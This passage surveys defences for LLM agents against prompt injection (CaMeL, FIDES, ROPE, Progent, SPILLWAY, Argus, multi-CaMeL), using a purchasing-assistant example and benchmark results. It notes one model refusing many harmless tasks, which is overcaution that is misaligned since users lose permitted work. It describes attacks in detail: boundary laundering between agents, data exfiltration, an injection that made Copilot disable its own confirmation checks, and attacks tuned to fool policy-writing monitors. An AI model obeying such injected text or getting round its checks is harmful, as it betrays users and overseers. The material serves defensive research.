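Hiding data recovered part of the loss in three of the four settings. In travel, the ordinary agent did better because the policy already let it use many of the tools it needed, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because some of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust rule forbids.

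### What an action reveals by happening

The purchasing program can leak information about the quotes even though its message to the supplier never changes and contains no price. If A knows how the company works, it can infer from receiving the request to hold its offer that both rivals quoted more.

Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Secret data affects which actions happen, so someone who sees the actions learns about the data. In an explicit flow, data passes from one value into another, as when a price goes into an email.

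FIDES blocks only explicit flows. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but judged it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent read something secret. They also leave out side channels such as timing, where an observer learns something from how long a step takes.

CaMeL has similar gaps. Narisetty and colleagues report that its developers demonstrated two side channels, one through indirect dependencies between steps and one through errors that an attacker can trigger. The developers also discussed a timing channel, which their implementation mitigates. Such channels usually reveal much less than a copied document would, but a small leak may be enough when the secret is whether a rival's bid was lower.

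*SPA* describes a 2026 system that does track implicit flows through branches and loops. It keeps a label, *pc*, for the circumstances in which a step runs. Inside a branch, that label absorbs the label of the condition:

pc′ = pc ⊔ label(condition)

Every action in the branch then carries pc′ as well as the labels of its inputs. In the purchasing program, the condition depends on all three quotes, so the action inside the branch is untrusted and only the company may learn that it happened. With a matching policy for outgoing email, SPA would reject the request to A even though its wording is fixed. SPA also checks the whole plan before running any of it, so the manager wouldn't get a comparison either. Rejecting the request is probably too strict for a purchasing department, which may be happy for a supplier to know it is in the lead.

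### Labels that last between requests

SPA was built mainly for agents that keep results from one request to the next. In the paper's example, a user asks on Monday for an invoice and tells the agent to remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice.

SPA stores the invoice with its label. On Tuesday the planning model receives only a description, which includes the format of the stored data, what it represents and which request produced it. The planner wrote the descriptive parts on Monday, before it had any outside text to read. The plan can retrieve the invoice, but the account number keeps its original label. If the payment tool requires a trusted account number, SPA rejects the plan.

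This prevents laundering through rewritten notes, because a summary of an untrusted document remains untrusted however many times a model rewrites it.

The researchers tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, and on a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests:

| | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, planning first but no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
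| AgentDojo, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, planning first but no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half and barely changed the attack success rate, which planning first had already brought close to zero. But these attacks mostly try to make an agent take extra actions. They seldom test false values inside planned actions, the weakness that labels address, and *SPA* acknowledges that they only weakly test delayed attacks through memory. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how much the labels reduce task completion than of how much protection they add.

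### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's published results look more favourable. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Later tests by other researchers found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *AgentSys* reran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. Attacks still never succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 30.0% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with four models on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of GitHub, shopping and everyday tasks. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the models.

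One reason is that the planning model has to write a correct program for data it has never seen, which stronger models do better. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extended CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the drop in completed tasks tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones. The 30% figure may therefore be a poor estimate for CaMeL with a leading model of late 2026.

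Better programming alone probably won't fix CaMeL's result on AgentDyn, because many of the tasks require the agent to revise its plan after reading something, and CaMeL is designed to prevent outside text from changing the plan.

### Giving each tool result its own worker

Two designs from 2026 let the agent keep planning as it goes. *AgentSys* describes one that isolates outside text. When the main agent calls a tool, it first declares the form of the answer it wants, such as a list of names and email addresses. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result, fills in that form and returns it. The main agent never sees the raw text, and its context doesn't accumulate old tool output.

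A worker can call further tools. Before it makes a call with side effects, a separate model checks whether the call fits the user's request. This checker receives the request and a record of tool calls, but no raw results. If it rejects the call, another model deletes anything in the tool result that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 30.66% with no defence to 2.19% with isolation alone and 0.78% with the full system. The full system completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent. *AgentSys* attributes this gain to the shorter context, which helps the model keep to the user's goal.

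The system behind these results doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee. A form can include text fields, through which an attacker's words can reach the main agent before it chooses its next action. The software checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON, a standard data format, not that it matches the declared form. The checker isn't fully isolated either, because the record it reads includes arguments written by workers that have seen the attacker's text.

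For the purchasing assistant, a form with only one number per quote would keep B's instruction away from the main agent, but the instruction might get through if the form also had a comments field.

### Rules about where a value may come from

ROPE, the system that Ma and colleagues built, lets the agent read outside text and change its plan freely. It restricts the values that go into sensitive parts of an action, such as the recipient of a payment. For each task, a model that sees only trusted information, including the user's request, chooses a rule for each of these values. Depending on the rule, the value must appear in:

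- the user's request or the user's own account details
- content from a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, such as an email from Alice's verified address
- the user's protected records, such as past transactions

Ordinary software then enforces the rule. If the user asks the agent to send a summary to the address in Alice's email, the software blocks an address that appears only on a web page. Rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker, because the software checks only the value and its source.

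With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. With no attack present, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, 46.7% without it and 18.3% with the next-best strict defence. Ma and colleagues also ran an automated attacker that repeatedly adjusted its injections to the defence, and it gained almost nothing against ROPE. These results are useful evidence, though they come from ROPE's own developers.

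ROPE checks that a value appears in an accepted source, but not why the agent chose it. If the rule accepts any account in the company's vendor register, an instruction from B could still lead the assistant to pay B, because B's account is in the register. If the rule instead requires the account to appear in the employee's request, the payment fails.

Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in the standard tests. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. In the other seven, the user had relied entirely on a source an attacker could write to for a sensitive value.

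ROPE usually refuses values of that last kind, even when they are genuine. In one task with no attack, the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The correct account number appeared only in the bill. The software could not distinguish a genuine number from one an attacker had put there, so the bill went unpaid. A company can avoid this by keeping its regular payees in a protected register, but the first bill from a new supplier will always pose the same problem.

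The attack success rate also depends on which model chooses the rules. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. When they substituted Gemini 3 Flash, it relaxed many more of the default rules, and the rate rose to 5.8%. When they forbade any relaxation, no attacks succeeded with any model they tried, but with the cheaper models the agent completed only 15–18% of tasks.

### Who assigns the first label

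All these systems can fail if the first label is wrong, even if they carry it correctly through every later step. Narisetty and colleagues point out that every scheme relies on something outside it to assign that first label, and that none of the systems they surveyed specifies this well.

Developers often have to assign the labels, and they may forget. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in 2026. The May announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), warns that the software treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the tool that opens suppliers' documents, B's instruction would count as trusted. Microsoft's documentation describes the opposite default, which treats results from an unlabelled tool as untrusted. That is safer, though a forgotten label can then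 block legitimate work. Anyone using the feature should check which default their version applies.

A platform can assign labels automatically, but it has to use rough rules. GitHub's server for connecting agents can label files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This would have prevented the 2025 leak described earlier, in which an issue on a public repository led an agent to expose private data. But a private repository can contain a customer's email or code copied from elsewhere, which the rule would label as trusted.

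Finer labels help when one result mixes sources. In an order history, the shop's software generates the order numbers, while sellers write the product descriptions. ROPE can accept the numbers and exclude the descriptions, but only if the tool's format separates them. Otherwise, ROPE treats the whole result as untrusted.

The FIDES experiment depended on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, which gave them a clear baseline but also fitted the labels to the attacks in advance. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious because of the large amount, which was labelled trusted, and changed the password without opening the untrusted description. In a real bank account, anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount,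 so an attacker could control that field too.

### When the user pastes hostile text

These designs usually treat the user's own request as trusted, because they make the plan from it. If the employee copies a paragraph from B's document into the request, B's instruction reaches the planning model directly. In CaMeL, that model could write a payment to B into the program, and the interpreter would run it as part of the plan unless a policy forbade it.

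Changing the label on the whole request doesn't solve this. SPA gives each request a single label, which passes to every value the planner copies from it. If the company marked the request as untrusted, SPA would reject any tool call that needs trusted input, including calls the employee wanted. The model that wrote the plan would also still have read the hostile paragraph.

Context minimisation can delete the request before the model writes its reply, but by then the model has already used the request to choose an action. It is better to separate pasted text before planning starts. The assistant's interface could detect a paste, store the text as an untrusted document and give the planner only the document's name, so that only the quarantined model reads the text. People also paste their own notes and instructions, so the interface would need to let the employee mark a passage as theirs.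 If the employee marked B's paragraph by mistake, the planner would receive the instruction in it, and the company would then depend on whatever limits it has set on the assistant's tools.

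## When one agent passes work to another

When one agent passes work to another, text from an outside document can gain the authority of a user's request. For example, when the purchasing assistant asks the second agent to send a message, it may include text from a supplier's document, and the second agent treats the whole request as if it came from its user.

In a common arrangement, a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, receives the user's request and calls specialist agents as if they were tools, sending each one text and waiting for a reply. Each specialist has its own context and tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues study systems in which these calls form a tree. The user interacts only with the top agent, and every other agent has a single caller, which it treats as its user.

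When work is split between agents, the one that reads suppliers' documents doesn't need to be able to send anything. That separation may not be enough to protect the system. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) found that attacks on the coordination between agents could succeed against models and frameworks that had withstood earlier kinds of attack.

### How untrusted text loses its label

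CaMeL protects a single agent by keeping outside text away from its planning model. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a system is safe if every agent in it runs CaMeL. They built one in which an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The notification agent could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

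1. The database agent's planner writes a program that fetches the records. The program returns them, including the injected instruction, without showing them to the planner.
2. The orchestrator's program has a quarantined model summarise the records. It then inserts the result into a sentence asking the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The orchestrator's planner never sees the records either.
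3. The notification agent's planner reads the completed sentence as its user's request. The injected instruction is now part of that request, so the planner writes a program that sends the Slack message and also emails the data to the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. One agent handles text as untrusted data, and the next receives it as a trusted instruction. The programs in the first two steps were the same with and without the injection, so checking those two agents would have revealed nothing wrong.

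Control-flow integrity can apply to a whole system as well as to a single agent. It requires every run to stay within a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Each of the three agents meets this definition, but the system as a whole does not. The notification agent's user was the orchestrator, and the agent followed a plan based on the orchestrator's instruction. The system's user was a person who had asked only for a Slack message, and no plan based on that request would include emailing a stranger.

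The experiment used none of CaMeL's security policies. A blanket ban on outside email would have stopped this attack. A rule against sending out private data might not have, because the notification agent's planner copied the summary into its own program as ordinary text, with no record that the text came from the applicants' database.

### Why the problem is general

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness isn't peculiar to their example. The proof assumes that agents are flexible in two ways:

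- For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any two tools an agent has, some instruction makes it call one and then call the other with input that depends on the first result. The two can be the same tool, and either can be another agent.

Under these assumptions, a tree of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if any tool in it returns untrusted data. The agent with that tool must have a specialist below it or a caller above it, because the tree has at least two agents.

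If an agent has a tool that returns untrusted data and a specialist agent below it, some instruction makes it call the tool and then send the specialist a request that depends on the result. The specialist's plan then depends on untrusted data.

When another agent calls this one, an instruction can make the caller ask for the tool's result and then send the same agent a second request based on the answer. For example, the purchasing assistant could ask a document-reading agent which product a quote covers, then ask it to find other documents about that product. The second request carries the supplier's text to the planner of the document-reading agent, which was supposed to contain that text.

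The assumptions are mild, since a system that violated them would be much less useful. A company can still build one. For example, if the orchestrator can send its specialists only requests that an employee wrote in advance, a supplier's words can't get into those requests, but the orchestrator also can't ask about anything the employee didn't foresee.

### When securing each agent was enough

Some attacks on a group of agents work only if they hijack one particular agent, so securing that agent stops them. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a company database with a public table and a private one. The attacker can't read the private table, but can insert text into the public one and wait for an employee with more access to ask a question. The database agent then reads the injected text, fetches the private data and gets the orchestrator to have a third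 agent email it out.

They ran the attack 3,000 times on each of five models from 2025. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the data about once every 4 to 9 queries, depending on the set-up. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked it once in 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. But when Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, the data leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the injected instruction, which hid signs of the attack that the stronger model might otherwise have detected.

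With CaMeL on every agent, this attack should fail at the start, because text in the public table can't make the database agent's planner add a query to the private one. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw no successes in five trials with GPT-5.2, but those trials are weaker evidence of protection than the design itself. An attack that worked 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all five, and a model as resistant as o4-mini would almost certainly pass without any defence.

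### Separate channels for instructions and values

To prevent boundary laundering, Peters-Gill and colleagues developed multi-CaMeL, which changes how one agent calls another. Suppose the purchasing assistant wants its messaging agent to send the manager a comparison that contains suppliers' text. An ordinary call puts everything into one string:

```
messaging_agent("Send this to the purchasing manager: " + comparison)
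```

Multi-CaMeL splits the call in two:

```
messaging_agent(
    message = "Send the comparison to the purchasing manager.",
    variables = {"comparison": comparison}
)
```

The messaging agent's planner reads only the message. Its program can fetch the comparison when it runs and pass it to the email tool, but the planner doesn't read the comparison.

The orchestrator's model is told to use the channels this way. In case it doesn't, the interpreter, which runs the model's program, enforces two rules: a message can't depend on the output of any tool, and values passed as variables keep the record of where they came from and who may read them.

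The first rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity. The top agent's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, so the messages in that plan, and the plans other agents make from them, also depend only on trusted information. Inserting each specialist's plan where its caller invokes it gives a single plan for the whole system. The second rule lets a policy apply across agents, so the messaging agent can refuse to send private data it received from another agent.

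Multi-CaMeL leaves some of CaMeL's weaknesses in place. A supplier can still give a false price or influence which branch of the plan runs. The existing interpreter can also miss some indirect dependencies. If a program picks between two messages because of something in a supplier's email, the interpreter may still treat the chosen message as trusted. The argument for control-flow integrity depends on the software enforcing the first rule perfectly, which the current version may not do.

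### Attack success and completed tasks

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo. It uses AgentDojo's tasks and injections but divides the tools in each setting among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator. They tested five models and attempted 949 attacks on each model with each defence.

Across the models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the rate ranged from 0.0% for GPT-5.5 to 36.1% for GPT-4.1. The 0.2% represents nine successes in 4,745 attempts, five on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

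All nine were cases of boundary laundering. In one task, the user asked for two people to be sent feedback on their websites. The orchestrator pasted the text of a website into its request to the Slack agent. The Slack agent's planner then followed an instruction in that text and sent a link to someone else.

The researchers also measured how many tasks the agents completed with no attack present, on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks:

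| Model | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
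| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself. Multi-CaMeL usually adds less, though on MultiAgentDojo it added 13 to 16 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the overall drop in scores modest for the strongest models they tested, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. That seems generous, because each lost about 20 points on one of the two benchmarks. Fable 5's scores on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a test of prompt injection. On the other 45 tasks, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

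As with CaMeL on a single agent, many of the failures came from planning before seeing any data. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find what its caller wanted and returned something similar, such as readings from a different period, and the caller's program continued as if it had the right data. A purchasing assistant could likewise end up comparing last year's prices.

### Why 0.2% doesn't contradict the proof

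The proof shows that at least one request lets outside text influence an agent's plan. The benchmark measures how often a fixed set of injections achieves the attacker's aim on a fixed set of tasks. Boundary laundering shows up in that measurement only if the orchestrator copies the injected text into another agent's request and that agent's planner obeys it, which often doesn't happen. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so its score of zero with CaMeL on each agent doesn't show whether the boundary between agents is safe.

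The attacks also weren't designed to cross that boundary. An attacker who knew how the agents divided the work could prepare text for the agent with the useful tools. The researchers' job-applicant example shows that such an attack can work when every agent runs CaMeL.

Even a 0.2% success rate may be too high for a busy system. Naik and colleagues point out that at that rate, or one success in 500 queries, a company of 100 people could leak data within five days. That works out to one query per person per day and assumes that every query encounters the injected text.

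The proof doesn't show that the danger is large, because a plan can depend on outside text harmlessly. For example, a search request might include a genuine product name from a quote.

Multi-CaMeL's 0.0% is also uncertain. With no successes in 949 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for each model still extends to 0.4%. For GPT-4.1, this overlaps with the interval of 0.2% to 1.2% for CaMeL on each agent. The stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL is that it blocks the route that all nine successful attacks took.

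### Agents with no common coordinator or owner

Peters-Gill and colleagues proved their result and tested their protocol only for trees of agents. They think multi-CaMeL could extend to an agent with several callers if that agent started each caller's work with a fresh context. Otherwise, text from one caller's documents could influence work for another. Agents that communicate as equals, through a message queue or shared memory, are harder to protect because there may be no top agent whose user's request determines the plan, and no clear call at which software could separate instructions from values.

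One agent can trigger another without calling it. *I'll just call you*, Lisichkin's poster at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, describes agents that worked on the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. One agent read proposals and problem reports from strangers and posted comments using the credentials of a privileged project member. A comment from such a member could start a second agent with wider powers. A stranger's injected text could therefore make the first agent post a comment that started the second.

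Google has since fixed the arrangement. It noted that an attacker would still have had to persuade a person to merge the malicious code (Antipov, 2026, *«Агент против агента»*). Pillar Security, where Lisichkin works, says a separate account for the first agent could have prevented most of the attack. The second agent's trigger could then have distinguished the first agent's comments from a project member's.

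Tracking sources is harder still when the agents belong to different organisations. Many such agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and that more than 150 organisations have adopted, according to *Securing Agentic AI* (2026). The paper also reports that when an agent passes a task on, the authorization request doesn't identify who originally asked or which agents have handled the task since. *AgentRFC* (2026) reports that no current protocol stops an agent from passing on powers that nobody gave it.

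Digital signatures can fill part of this gap. *HDP* (2026) proposes signed records of which person authorised a task, but acknowledges that they don't prevent prompt injection. A genuine signature on the purchasing assistant's request would prove that the assistant sent it, but not whether some of the text came from a supplier's document. Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, combined signatures with tracking of where text came from, and reports that injections between agents fell by 91% in a test system of six agents. The result doesn't show how well this would work between companies that don't trust each other's software.

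Suppose the purchasing assistant asks a freight company's agent to arrange a delivery and passes along the supplier's shipping notes as a separate value. The purchasing company can't check that the freight company's software keeps those notes away from its planner, and the freight company can't check that the rest of the message contains none of the supplier's text. The freight company could treat the whole request as untrusted and allow only what this customer is entitled to ask for, which would protect its other customers. But the purchasing company is entitled to change its own delivery address, so an instruction hidden in the notes could still redirect the goods.

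## Permissions, plan changes and human approval

The purchasing company may change its delivery address, but it doesn't need to be able to do so for every delivery. If the freight company accepted only addresses that an employee had registered in advance, a new address in the shipping notes would have no effect.

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only the permissions its current task needs. An agent that has signed in correctly can still have far more power than its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

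### A check that every action must pass

Permissions limit an agent only if something enforces them. Security engineers call the enforcing component a reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a 1972 report for the US Air Force, and least privilege to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

- Every action passes through it. If the purchasing assistant can run commands as well as use a payment tool, and a command can reach the payment service directly, a check on the payment tool isn't enough.
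- The agent can't alter it. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, cite a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot. An injected instruction could make the agent edit a settings file so that commands no longer needed a person's confirmation. The agent then ran the attacker's command.
- It is small enough for people to verify. Engineers can fully check a few lines of code that compare a payment with a limit. They can't do that with a language model that judges whether a payment seems reasonable.

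### Two rules for the purchasing assistant

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to compare the quotes from suppliers A, B and C. During that task, one rule limits which tools it may use:

```
allow search_mail, open_quote, write_comparison
```

The next day the employee chooses A's offer of 9,200 and asks the assistant to pay. Another rule now limits the arguments, the values that go into the tool:

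```
allow schedule_payment
    when account == registered_account("Supplier A")
    and amount <= 9200
```

The monitor blocks every call that no rule allows.

| | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on tools, during the comparison | A deposit to B, or a message that tells B what A quoted | A search of the mailbox for something unrelated, or a comparison that misrepresents A's offer |
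| Rule on arguments, during the payment | A payment to B, to an unregistered account, or of more than 9,200 | A second payment of 9,200 to A |

The company could close the last gap by allowing only one payment. That wouldn't fix the misleading comparison, because an employee misled into choosing B would put B's account in the payment rule.

### Progent: a model writes the rules

A company can write such rules by hand for routine tasks, but not for every request an employee might make. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write them:

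1. The model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes an initial policy. It hasn't yet seen any outside text.
2. Ordinary software checks each tool call against the policy. If it blocks a call, it returns an error, and the agent can try something else.
3. After a call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update. It sees the call but not the result.
4. If an update might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
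5. An SMT solver, a program that can work out whether one set of logical conditions implies another, compares the new policy with the old one.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that it allows nothing the old one didn't. A policy that would allow even one new call needs approval. Injected text may mislead the model in step 4, but it can't widen the agent's permissions unless someone or something approves the change.

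In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent needs approval to read mail and post messages. Once it learns the user's Slack name, the policy automatically restricts messages to that name. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the agent has no permission to send email, and adding that permission would require approval.

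This guarantee is only as strong as the broadest policy anyone has approved. If a hurried user lets the agent message anybody, the agent is allowed to message an attacker until someone narrows the policy.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. The test automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to that result. Without updates, the initial policy cut the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before it read anything an attacker could have altered.

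Shi and colleagues left out two injections that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that need no extra permission. The 1.0% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a supplier could bias a recommendation.

### What the replication can settle

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the experiment three times. They also wrote an attack adapted to Progent, which was meant to get the policy writer to allow a harmful action by presenting it as a necessary step that someone had already authorised.

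| Setting | No defence | Progent | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one overall, perhaps because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the difference comes from a weaker attack and isn't evidence that Progent is a strong defense.

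The choice of model makes the result harder to interpret. An attack can fail because the defence blocks it or because the agent ignores it or fails to carry it out, as small models often do. In Workspace, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so that setting doesn't test the defence. A stronger agent might carry out attacks that Qwen couldn't, but a stronger policy writer might allow fewer of them.

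The three runs gave similar results, which suggests that the measurement is stable. They used the same tasks and attacks, so they don't show whether other attacks would fail. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try automatically optimised attacks, or attacks that use only tools the policy already allows.

With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack in this test also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

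Later evidence shows why one adapted attack isn't enough. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, ran Progent with GPT-4o-mini against a published set of attacks that other researchers had optimised against it:

| Setting | Progent, standard attack | Progent, optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 9.7% | 10.4% |
| Slack | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Travel | 2.9% | 12.1% |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the policies, so the attack success rates may be higher than they would be with a better model. Progent still helped a lot, since the same attacks succeeded 33–57% of the time against an undefended agent. But these attacks succeeded noticeably more often than the standard attack in two of the three settings.

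### Checking where an action goes

SPILLWAY, which appeared in November 2026, checks the target of an action instead of using a policy for each task. The target might be the recipient of an email or the account that will receive a payment. It must come from the user's request or from a field that an outsider normally can't write, such as the sender's address that a mail service attaches to a message. Some fixed rules cover targets the user named indirectly. SPILLWAY reads these fields before the program turns the email into text for the model, so it doesn't treat a passage in the body that imitates another email's sender line as a real field.

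Two other parts keep the agent useful. One deletes passages that look like injected instructions before the agent reads them. The other is a language model that can reverse some refusals, such as when the user asked the agent to send a report to an address in the meeting notes. The model can't approve a target that appeared in a deleted passage. In a test without the deletion step, and so without this restriction, it approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

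Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with three models in four AgentDojo settings. None of the 2,847 attacks sent an action to an attacker's target. When there was no attack, the agents completed 52.2% of tasks with SPILLWAY and 54.0% without it.

One of the deletion rules matches the template of AgentDojo's standard attack, which makes that attack easier to stop than a real one. The target check alone also stopped every attack on the one model where Lim and colleagues tested it separately, so the zero attack success rate doesn't depend entirely on that rule. The deletion step mainly helped the agent finish its work, raising task completion under attack by about ten percentage points in Slack and Travel. An automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against SPILLWAY 0.6% of the time on average. Neither test used an attacker that adapted its attempts to SPILLWAY.

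The bigger problem for the purchasing company is that the attacker may be a supplier. B's address arrives in the sender field of B's own email, so SPILLWAY might accept a message to B that reveals A's price. The guarantee from Lim and colleagues does not cover harmful content sent to a legitimate target. They tested emails from an attacker's own address, but only one of those 126 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, so the defence had little to prevent.

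### Checks in the operating system

Coding agents pose a different problem, because a single tool that runs commands can do almost anything. Permitting the tool outright therefore allows too much, and the text of a command may not show everything it will do.

Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, also published in November 2026, to check what happens when the command runs. A program has to send the operating system a request to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Argus runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can hold such a request until it has a decision. It works out from the user's task which files and sites the agent may use. If a request isn't covered, another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges it from a structured record. When Argus refuses a request, it stops only the process that made it, so the agent can carry on.

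Argus also tracks secrets from one process to the next. If one command reads a password file and another tries to upload its contents, Argus connects the two, even if each would have been acceptable alone.

Kashyap and colleagues tested 126 attack scenarios five times each and counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one run. The table adds up their results for each kind of attack because some of the paper's overall percentages leave out 15 scenarios.

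| Model | Successful scenarios, no defence | Successful scenarios, Argus | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 123 | 49 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 35 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 0 | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78 | 47 | 27.9% |

Argus did well against attacks that ran unusual commands or stole credentials, and worse against those that used the file reads, searches and web requests ordinary work requires. Fourteen of the 49 successful attacks on GPT-5.1 came from instructions placed in the user's own task, which Argus is designed to trust. Even without those, attacks succeeded in more than a quarter of the scenarios on three of the four models.

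Only six scenarios probed Argus's own rules. On each of the same three models, three of the six attacks succeeded, no fewer than without Argus. Six scenarios are too few for a reliable success rate, but the results offer no evidence that Argus withstands an attacker who knows how it works.

The operating system is also a poor place to check a payment, because payments to A and B may both look like a connection to the same payment service. Argus suits an agent that runs programs on a computer, but the purchasing assistant needs a check that can read the payee and the amount.

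### When the plan has to change

All these systems must handle tasks that turn out differently than expected. Fixed plans like CaMeL's can't adapt, so Xiang and colleagues argued in March 2026 for letting agents revise their plans and permissions as they work.

In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service. The service returns an error because the address in the plan no longer works, so the agent has to read the new documentation to find the right one. A plan with branches can cover some of these surprises, but nobody can predict them all.

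Benchmarks may hide this drawback. Xiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, which found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a new plan or policy. A system that never replans could fail all six and still complete 94% of the tasks.

Every plan update gives whoever wrote an outside text, such as a web page, another chance to influence what the agent does. Xiang and colleagues call this the central problem for their approach. The model that judges each change would therefore receive only a structured record. The record might show a proposal to replace one address for billing data with another, and where the new address came from, but not the text of the page that recommended it.

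This removes most of an attacker's opportunity to argue with the judge, but the value the attacker chose remains. A false address looks much like a real one in a structured record, and the judge no longer sees the surrounding text that might have given it away. Xiang and colleagues aim to make simple attacks unlikely to work and serious ones laborious, but they don't promise a guarantee.

They also criticised Progent for giving unrestricted tool results to the model that updates its policy. The May 2026 version still lets that model read the results, but the solver now identifies every update that would add a permission. The remaining dispute is over who should approve those additions.

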